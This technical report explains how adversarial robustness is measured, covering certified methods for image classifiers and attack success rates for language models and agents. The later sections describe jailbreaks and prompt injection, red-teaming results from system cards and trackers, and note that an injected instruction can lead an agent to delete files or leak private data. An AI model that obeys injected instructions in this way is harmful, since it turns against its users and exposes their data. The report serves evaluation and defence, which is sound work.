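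CLEVER's theory requires a function without sudden jumps, which a staircase function doesn't satisfy. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. This meets the requirement, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random points almost never land on one. He also pointed out that computers round every number, so even a smooth function has tiny jumps in practice. CLEVER's users get no warning when this makes the result wrong.

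In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers with full access to the model, who know whether it contains a rounding step and can get around it with BPDA, as attackers do. To test this, they scored a 121-layer network on 100 ImageNet images, taking the runner-up class as the target. Neither reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3 nor compressing the images as JPEGs inflated the average score, which was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with reduced colour and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

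The reply works for masking that the tester knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if users could find and remove the cause of the masking. His main objection stands, because a tester who gets a high score still can't tell whether the model is robust or masks its gradients in a way nobody has noticed. Using BPDA also breaks the link between the score and a proven distance, because the sampled gradients are no longer those of the deployed model.

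CLEVER is more useful as a check on an attack. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the distance the attack needed may mean a stronger attack exists. It may also mean the score is too low, so a tester who sees such a gap should try stronger attacks before drawing any conclusion.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a proof, but it does so by changing the model. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the original model (the base classifier) classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. This majority vote is the smoothed classifier. The noise is Gaussian, which means that each brightness value changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To certify one image, Cohen and colleagues do the following:

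1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, for example "cat".
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the cats.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of "cat" under noise, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If p is above 0.5, return "cat" and the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a random value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28.

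Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound p is then about 0.90, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With only 1,000 copies, 903 of them labeled "cat", p would be about 0.87 and the radius 0.56. More samples can therefore increase the radius without any change to the model, up to a limit. Even if all 100,000 copies are labeled "cat", the radius is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

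The proof relies on overlap. When an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and for a small move the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most "cat" votes from such a move. Its boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and at right angles to the move. For this classifier, moving the image by a distance d lowers the probability of "cat" to

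Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability of "cat" from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "cat" no longer has a majority. For any other base classifier with the same p, the probability after the same move is at least as high. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the network's internal structure, and the method works for networks of any size.

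The calculation assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival class. If the tester can also show that no rival class gets more than a share q of the votes, the radius becomes (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p at 0.90 and q at 0.05, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.73.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, explains that smoothing replaces the original model and certifies the replacement. An operator who certifies the majority vote but deploys the base classifier to save computing time has no guarantee for the deployed model.

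It also covers only the chosen distance measure. For example, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 doesn't cover the per-pixel budget of 8/255. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the Euclidean distance is 1.74. The radius covers a change of just under 3/255 to every value.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. A tester who certifies 1,000 images can expect up to one of the radii to be wrong.

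Classifying 100,000 copies of each image takes too much computation for live use. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the majority class, but may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie to force an abstention. If an operator sends abstentions to human reviewers, some attackers will probably try to overload the reviewers.

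Smoothing also needs a base classifier that can cope with noise, and most can't unless they have been trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as the sum of all pixel changes. At a distance of 0.5, a method that uses uniform instead of Gaussian noise certified 69.8% of images for a network trained on noisy images but only 10.2% for a network with ordinary training, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

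### Certified accuracy

A wrong answer can have a large certified radius, for example when a model labels a cat "dog" under almost any noise. Testers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Errors, abstentions and correct answers with a radius below r all lower this share.

Suppose a smoothed version of the invented classifier gets 850 of the 1,000 images right, and 480 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 48%. The tester then attacks the same smoothed classifier with Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, and it still gets 700 images right. Its true robust accuracy at this distance is between 48% and 70%, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates. For the 220 images that stayed correct under attack but weren't certified at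 0.5, the tester has neither an adversarial example nor a proof that none exists.

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a noise level σ of 0.25, and this model's clean accuracy was 67%. With σ at 1.0, they certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.0, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

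### Proofs from the network's structure

Developers can also build a network so that its scores provably cannot change faster than a known rate. Dividing the margin by that rate gives a certified radius. CLEVER uses the same formula, but with an estimated rate. For an ordinary network, a tester can calculate a proven limit on the rate by multiplying the maximum rates of all its layers, but the result is usually far too high. Ten layers that could each double a change would give a limit of 1,024, even if no real change ever grows that much.

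*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using layers that mostly rotate or shift their inputs and so can't enlarge a change to them. One of its networks, with 512 million parameters and synthetic images added to its training data, had a clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a Euclidean distance of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These certificates don't rely on sampling, so they have no chance of statistical error. On ImageNet, however, the largest network, with two billion parameters, certified only 22.4% of images at a distance of 1.0. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% of 500 images at that distance.

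Formal verification works on existing networks. A verifier starts with the range that each pixel can take within the budget, such as 112 to 128 for a pixel at 120, and calculates the range of every internal value, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The calculated ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, when two internal values always rise together, simple range arithmetic still allows one to rise while the other falls. A verifier that uses only these ranges may therefore fail to certify a safe image.

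Exact methods split the problem into cases, for instance by whether a particular unit in the network is active, and check each case. With enough time, they either prove that a given distance is safe or find an adversarial example within it. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so these methods quickly become impractical as networks grow.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used to test verification tools in the field's annual contest. The main track included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. A secondary track included vision transformers, a newer type of image network that is harder to verify, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. These had a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 and were tested with a budget of 1/255. The same track included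 a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. The tools did not necessarily solve every case at these sizes. Because verifiers can contain bugs, the contest awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

### Why certified scores are lower than attack scores

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is well below the robust accuracy measured with attacks. The network that Hu and colleagues certified at a distance of 108/255 reached a certified accuracy of 55.8%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, that distance allows each value to change by just under 2 steps of 1/255. The leading model on the RobustBench leaderboard in spring 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against attacks that could change each value by 8 steps. The certified figure is lower even though its budget, spread evenly, is only about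 a quarter as large. However, the two models were trained to resist different kinds of change, so the methods of measurement explain only part of the gap.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both robustness under attack and certified accuracy for a smoothed classifier that detects malicious network traffic. In one of four comparisons, 91.4% of the samples it had classified correctly stayed correct under attack, while its certified accuracy was 67.5%. The gap between the two figures ranged from 16.7 to 32.0 percentage points across the four comparisons.

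Part of this gap comes from different denominators. The 91.4% adversarial accuracy covers only samples the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy covers all samples. If clean accuracy were 90%, robust accuracy over all samples would be 82.3%.

The attack was also fairly weak, because the researchers designed the altered samples to fool a substitute model and then tried them on the smoothed classifier. A direct attack would probably have succeeded more often and lowered the 91.4%.

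They certified each sample with only 200 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, 200 copies that all agree support a radius of at most 1.8σ, less than half of what 100,000 copies can support. The proof also has to hold for the most fragile base classifier that would give the same votes, and the actual one is probably less fragile. More copies and stronger attacks would narrow the gap from both sides, but the part due to this worst-case assumption would remain.

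### Computing cost and when to use each method

The table gives rough times for 1,000 images on one GPU. The times for CLEVER and smoothing come from 2018 and 2019 hardware, so current machines should be considerably faster.

| Method | Cost per image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, ResNet-50, one rival class | 4 to 42 minutes | 3 to 29 days |
| Randomized smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 15 seconds | 4 hours |
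| Randomized smoothing, ImageNet | 110 seconds | 31 hours |
| Network with a built-in limit on its rate of change | One ordinary classification | About as long as a clean accuracy test |
| Formal verification, small vision transformer | Up to the time limit of 100 seconds | Up to 28 hours |

The range for CLEVER reflects the number of batches. Weng and colleagues found that 50 to 100 batches usually gave a reasonable estimate, although their main experiments used 500. For smoothing, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certification nearly ten times faster than the standard method. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that assumes the network is roughly linear around each image, which the original proof doesn't require.

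New attacks don't invalidate a correct proof, so the operator learns almost nothing new by certifying the same images again if the model hasn't changed. Certification therefore belongs mainly in the release test, where the operator should repeat it for every update. A monthly run is worthwhile for newly labelled images from recent traffic, because drift may have brought in images that the model handles less securely. With smoothing, certifying 200 new images of CIFAR-10 size would take about 50 minutes at the 2019 speed. For a network with a built-in limit, certification takes little enough computation to include in every monthly test.

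Formal verification suits release tests of small networks or small, critical components. CLEVER, if used at all, also belongs in the release test, perhaps on 100 images as a check on the attacks. Many deployed classifiers are large networks with neither smoothing nor a built-in limit. Their operators can't get a useful certificate without changing the model, so their monthly figure has to be robust accuracy under attack.

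## Metrics for language models and agents

A pixel budget works because a small change in brightness leaves a picture looking the same. Text has no comparable measure. Adding "not" to "you may pay this invoice" takes only three letters but reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Attackers also rarely need to stay close to an original text, because any wording that produces the forbidden output will do. Threat models for language models therefore limit other things, such as the number of attempts, the length of the conversation and the attacker's knowledge of the system.

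Robust accuracy doesn't work well for language models and agents either. A request to summarise an email has many acceptable answers, so testers usually count harmful outputs instead of correct ones.

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get help that the developers trained the model to refuse. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow the instruction as though it came from the user. Prompt injection matters most for agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. An agent that follows an injected instruction can delete files or send private data to a stranger.

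### Four choices behind an attack success rate

The usual metric is the attack success rate. It depends on which harmful goals and attacks the tester chooses, how many attempts each goal gets, and how a judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. A goal might be to make the model write a phishing email. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another language model.

Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, and the judge counts 100 successes among the 5,000 answers. The rate per attempt is 2%. If 30 of the goals account for all the successes, the rate per goal is 30%. Tests of agents usually call this the rate per scenario, where a scenario is one task with one harmful goal. With n scenarios and K attempts at each,

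Rate per attempt = (1/nK) · Σᵢ Σₖ J(rᵢₖ)

Rate per scenario = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₖ J(rᵢₖ)

where rᵢₖ is the model's answer to attempt k in scenario i, and J is 1 if the judge counts that answer as a success and 0 if not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, although published rates usually give the share of goals. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they publish.

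The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. The network company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with whole conversations, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 2.7% with single prompts and 24.7% in conversations. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, it was 64.9% with single prompts and 30.9% in conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Cisco ran 30,090 single prompts but 1,456 conversations. If it divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 97, and the margin of error for GPT-5.4's 24.7% is about nine percentage points.

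Attack success rates also depend on the model's settings. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that reasoning is off by default, and that Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation that showed such differences. An operator who relies on a rate published for one setting but deploys the model in another may therefore be badly misinformed.

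### The effect of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model resists 98% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once, with a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some goals are much easier to reach than others. A rate of 2% per attempt could come from any of these models:

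| Chance per attempt | Goals reached at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% for all 100 goals | About 64 |
| 4% for 50 goals, zero for the other 50 | About 43 |
| 100% for 2 goals, zero for the other 98 | 2 |

If the attempts at each goal are independent, differences in success rate between goals can only lower the result below what the formula gives for the average rate. Other effects can raise or lower it. Attackers learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but an operator can also notice and block a long run of attempts more easily.

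In published results, the formula tends to overestimate attack success rates. The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The estimate was fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, so a tester who needs the rate at 100 attempts should measure it directly.

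Chouldechova and colleagues show how an average can conceal this. They collected 49 answers from Llama 2, an older open model, to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 different settings. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except when the answers were extremely random. But as the answers became more random, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose. More requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and small chances add up over 49 tries. The average hardly changed because other requests became less likely to succeed.

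The rate per attempt is more useful when many people might each run into one attack, such as an injection on a public web page, while the rate per scenario is more useful when one attacker can keep trying. An operator should track both because a change to the system can improve one and worsen the other.

### Judges and their errors

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a harmless answer as a success. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

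TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each model succeed exactly half the time and the judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These rates would result if the judge recognised 90% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counted 30% of failed ones as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

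A judge's false positives distort the measured attack success rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also flags 2% of failures. The measured rate is then 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the apparent successes are false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of answers at random, about 40% of goals will show at least one false success in 50 attempts, even if no attack works.

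In practice, judges disagree about attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which a phrase-matching judge gave one attack a success rate of zero against every model, while another judge gave it up to 43%. In a different comparison, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

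To correct for these errors, the tester can have people check a sample of answers from each version of the model, estimate the TPR and FPR from the sample, and calculate

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the measured rate of 60%, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, the true value. The sample needs to include both answers that the judge marked as failures and answers it marked as successes. If the judge is itself a language model, the tester should also use the same version of it in every test, because an update to the judge can change the rate even if the tested model stays the same.

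It is often easier to judge whether an attack succeeded against an agent than against a model that only produces text, because a program can check whether the agent leaked data or deleted a file. Evaluators still need to define success carefully. If an agent starts to follow an injected instruction and then stops, the attack may count as a success in one test and a failure in another.

### IBM's adversarial robustness score

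Some commercial products calculate a robustness metric for the operator, including watsonx.governance, IBM's software for monitoring AI systems. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* documents the product's score, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The score applies to a prompt template, which is a set of standing instructions with variables that an application fills in for each request. A template might contain the rules for a customer-service assistant and a variable for the customer's question. The score therefore describes the model and the operator's instructions together, and it can change when either does.

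IBM sorts attacks into three categories. Basic attacks ask directly for unwanted output and target models without protective training. Intermediate attacks use ordinary language to prepare the model to follow the attacker's instructions. Advanced attacks require knowledge of how the model encodes text, or access to internal resources. A single score can hide differences between categories, for example if a new model refuses more basic attacks but fewer advanced ones.

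The judge is a list of phrases that indicate a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that". An answer that contains none of them counts against the template. IBM acknowledges that this underestimates robustness when a model asks a clarifying question, explains what is wrong with the request or deflects it with unrelated information. Models also refuse in different words, so the list needs regular updates. The score may fall when an operator switches to an equally safe model that words its refusals differently.

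For these reasons IBM describes the score as a lower bound on the model's actual robustness. If a tester runs 100 attacks, the model might handle 90 of them safely but deflect 12 of those 90 without using a listed phrase, so the detector finds only 78 refusals. The score is then 0.78, while the model's true resistance to these attacks is 0.90, so IBM's description is correct in this example.

But phrase matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal, because a model may write "I cannot help with that" and then provide the harmful information anyway. If it does this in three of the ten remaining cases, the score rises to 0.81. The security company F5 also uses a phrase list in its testing product, which looks for a vulnerability only if the answer contains no refusal phrase, so it could miss such answers too. If such answers outnumbered the missed refusals, the score would be too high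 even for the attacks in the test.

The score also covers only the attacks that IBM's software runs. As with image classifiers, the failure of one attack doesn't mean that others will fail. If better attacks produced harmful answers for 40 of the same 100 goals, robustness would be at most 0.60, below the supposed lower bound of 0.81. The score is a lower bound only on the share of these attacks that the model resists, and only if the model rarely refuses and then complies in the same answer. IBM says that the attacks need periodic updates to cover new threats.

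Each evaluation needs at least 50 inferences, or runs of the model, per template variable. IBM warns that scores differ slightly between evaluations because of sampling. With 50 independent attacks and a true refusal rate of 90%, the score would fall between about 0.82 and 0.98 in 95% of evaluations, so a drop from 0.92 to 0.86 could easily be due to chance. More runs reduce this variation but cost more.

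IBM lists a lower threshold of 0 and an upper threshold of 1. No score can fall outside this range, so an operator who wants a warning has to choose a stricter limit.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

A template that answered every message with "I cannot help with that" would get a perfect score from IBM's metric, even though it would be useless. Testers therefore also need requests that resemble the harmful ones but that the model should help with. The share of these it refuses plays a role similar to a classifier's clean accuracy, because it shows how much the model's resistance to attacks reduces its usefulness to ordinary users.

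Anthropic used such a pair of tests in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. A system card is a developer's report of its tests of a new model. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests about computer security and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each request ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.37% compared with 89.00%) but succeeded on fewer of the permitted ones (91.55% compared with 99.82%). Over 610 runs of each kind, Sonnet 5 gave about 20 fewer harmful answers and failed to help with about 50 more legitimate requests. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm each harmful answer could do and how many legitimate users the model turns away.

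### Prompt injection results in system cards

The same system card states the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Anthropic's safeguards include probes, which inspect the results of an agent's tool use for injected instructions, and in some products a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the results for Opus 5 with its extended reasoning on:

| Type of task | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards: attempts | Without safeguards: scenarios | With safeguards: attempts | With safeguards: scenarios |
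|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The success rates per attempt for coding and for operating a computer are almost identical, but the successes are distributed very differently. In the computer tests, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. In the coding tests, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, across 13 scenarios, nearly a third of those tested. If all the coding scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success.

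For another model, Claude Mythos 5, turning on the probes in the coding tests lowered the attack success rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. The difference may be due to chance, but reporting only one of the two measures would have made the result look misleadingly clear. In the browsing tests, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with the safeguards on, but the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

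Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact task and risk detection when they try repeatedly. However, the coding test was less demanding in one respect, because Gray Swan had developed its automated attacker against earlier models, though on the same 40 scenarios. An attacker that had learned from Opus 5's own responses might have done better.

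Attack success rates on one type of task are a poor guide to rates on another. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The zero rate for coding may not apply to other coding tasks either. In the July tests, the newer Opus 4.8 followed injected instructions in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with safeguards off.

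Both Anthropic and OpenAI also report results from a benchmark of Gray Swan's, which consists of successful attacks from public competitions. The figures show how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Source | Model | Number of attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0% | Off |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 20.0% | Unclear |
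| OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% | Unclear |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% | On |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with 20.0% and 27.0%. OpenAI's larger set includes attacks from a later competition, which may explain the difference. Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different sets of attacks. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's on one set, and Astra's was just under a third of it on the other, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant but doesn't establish it.

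OpenAI's internal figures look much better. Its model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material, so 0.21% succeeded. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds would be about 3%, not 8.5%, so the two tests must differ in more than the number of attempts. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI generated the internal attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. A model may well resist attacks like those in its training better than attacks that people invented independently.

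In OpenAI's tests of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded. So did about 0.05% of direct injections, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly warns that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how often attackers try, what the agent can access and whether someone stops the attack.

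A public tracker that Gray Swan has since launched shows an even wider range. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed injected instructions within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also supplies testing tools to developers such as Anthropic.

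Low published attack success rates have often risen under adaptive testing, and Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Using the same goals and judge does not guarantee that both conditions hold.

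Their main example is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack was allowed 392 answers to each request, the most promising of which went to the judge, while the established attack was allowed only one. If a request has even a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 independent tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. The two rates are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

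Comparing attacks at an equal number of attempts may still not show that any of them works better than repeating the original request. Another study compared 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts each, with a baseline of one answer per request. The best attack had a success rate of 88% against a version of Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the study's original requests without any attack and collected 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. They used a different judge, so the five-point difference is only approximate.

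The same study's list of 160 supposedly harmful requests was also flawed, because it included harmless ones, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such a list partly measures how willing a model is to answer reasonable questions.

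Some tests define success so differently that their results cannot be converted into one another. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It reports the cost of finding one, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found none after spending more than $14,200. Cost is easier to relate to an attacker's resources than a percentage is, but the $14,200 figure applies only to FAR.AI's search, and a better method might find a jailbreak for less.

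To make rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities suit the intended comparison, check that fulfilling each request would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. For an operator who tests one system repeatedly, this means keeping the goals, the number of attempts and the judge fixed, and checking the judge again whenever the model changes.

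Keeping the attacks fixed biases the comparison if the tester developed them against the old model. OpenAI notes that its older models do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks because the attackers designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. Anthropic likewise excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark because participants in the competition had developed attacks against it. A new version can therefore score better on a fixed set only because nobody has attacked it yet. To find out whether it is more robust, the tester also has to develop attacks against the new version, with the same effort and number of attempts as for the old one.

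## Writing an explanation of a metric

A metric explanation is a plain statement of what a metric's value means, the conditions under which it holds, and how certain it is. It differs from an explanation of an individual decision, such as a map of the pixels that led a classifier to label a photograph "cat". A company can have good tools for explaining decisions and still report robustness figures that its managers don't understand.

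A complete explanation has eight parts. The conditions come before the number, because a reader who sees "62%" first may decide what it means before reading them.

1. What the testers tested: the model version, the system around it and the test inputs.
2. The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits.
3. The value and its denominator, preferably as counts.
4. Whether higher is better.
5. The uncertainty, from the size of the sample and from attacks nobody has tried.
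6. The comparison with the last report and with the requirement.
7. What the value does not show.
8. What the reader should decide.

Writers often don't say whether a higher score is better because they find it obvious, but even specialists get it wrong. The International Telecommunication Union's *Trustworthiness evaluation for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2022) gives guidance on rating telecoms networks that run with little human control. Its formula for stability is a weighted sum of several ratios, one of which is the share of time lost to interruptions. Taken literally, the formula gives a network that is down 30% of the time a higher stability score than an otherwise identical one that is never down.

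### A robust accuracy of 62%

For the invented classifier, a full explanation could read:

> Testers attacked version 5 of the image classifier, with no filter in front of it, using 1,000 labelled photographs. The simulated attacker wanted any wrong answer, knew everything about the model and could change every brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255, too little to change what a person sees. Without an attack, the classifier got 940 photographs right. It got 620 of those right under attack too, which is a robust accuracy of 62% of the 1,000 photographs (higher is better). On similar photographs, the same attacks would probably leave between 59% and 65% right, but a stronger attack could lower the figure. Version 4 got 630 right in the same test. Version 5 got 30 of those wrong and 20 others right, a difference that could be due to chance. Version 5 meets the required minimum of 60% on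 these photographs, but too narrowly to be sure that it would on others. The test did not cover larger changes, such as cropping, or measure how often attackers will try. The service owner should decide whether staff need to check the classifier's answers where a mistake would be serious.

The range is a 95% confidence interval, 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000). It accounts only for chance in which photographs ended up in the test. Nobody can calculate a similar range for attacks that don't exist yet, so the explanation has to mention such attacks in words.

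The common short version, "the model is 62% secure", can mislead readers. The attack failed on 66%, not 62%, of the photographs that the classifier had first got right, and customers will see an error rate close to 6%, not 38%, as long as hardly anyone attacks. "Secure" also suggests protection against theft of the model or tampering with its training data, which the test didn't examine. "38% of attacks succeed" is wrong too, because the 38% includes the 60 photographs that the classifier misclassified without any attack.

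### A certified radius of 0.64

A certified radius belongs to a single input, so its explanation has to begin there:

> This figure is for one photograph of a cat. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the photograph, and the majority answer is "cat". The attacker may know everything about the model and may change the photograph by a total distance of up to 0.64, for example by changing 100 brightness values by 16 steps out of 255 each. A proof shows that no such change can alter the majority answer. This maximum distance is called the radius, and a larger radius is better. There is at most a 0.1% chance that the calculated radius is too large. The previous version had a radius of 0.60 for this photograph, and the requirement is 0.50. The figure does not apply to other photographs, and changes larger than 0.64 might fool the classifier. Before approving the release,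 the service owner should look at the result for the whole test set, where the classifier got 480 of 1,000 photographs right with a radius of at least 0.50.

"The model withstands changes of up to 64%" contains two mistakes. First, the radius of 0.64 is a distance, not a percentage. Turning an all-black CIFAR-sized picture completely white changes it by a distance of 55.4, so 0.64 is just over 1% of the largest possible change. Second, a certified radius applies only to one photograph. Another may have a radius of 0.1 or none at all, so the decision in the example depends on certified accuracy over the whole test set.

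The proof shows that no attack within a distance of 0.64 succeeds, but the nearest adversarial example could be much further away. People who know that 0.64 is a distance sometimes still write, incorrectly, that "attacks above 0.64 succeed".

### An attack success rate of 2% per attempt

For the earlier example of a language model test, a full explanation could read:

> Testers tried to make the customer-service assistant produce harmful output, with its usual instructions and filters in place. They made 50 single-prompt attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, without knowledge of the model's internals. A judging program counted successes in 100 of the 5,000 attempts (2%), with at least one success for 30 goals. Lower is better for both figures. With the same methods and judge, attackers would probably reach between 22% and 40% of similar goals within 50 attempts. The judge's mistakes could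 move these figures in either direction. Last month, the same test gave 2.6% of attempts and 29 goals, so the assistant now resists more attempts but about as many goals. It still exceeds the limit of 25 goals. The test did not cover longer conversations. The service owner should decide whether to block accounts after repeated refusals until the developers have improved the assistant.

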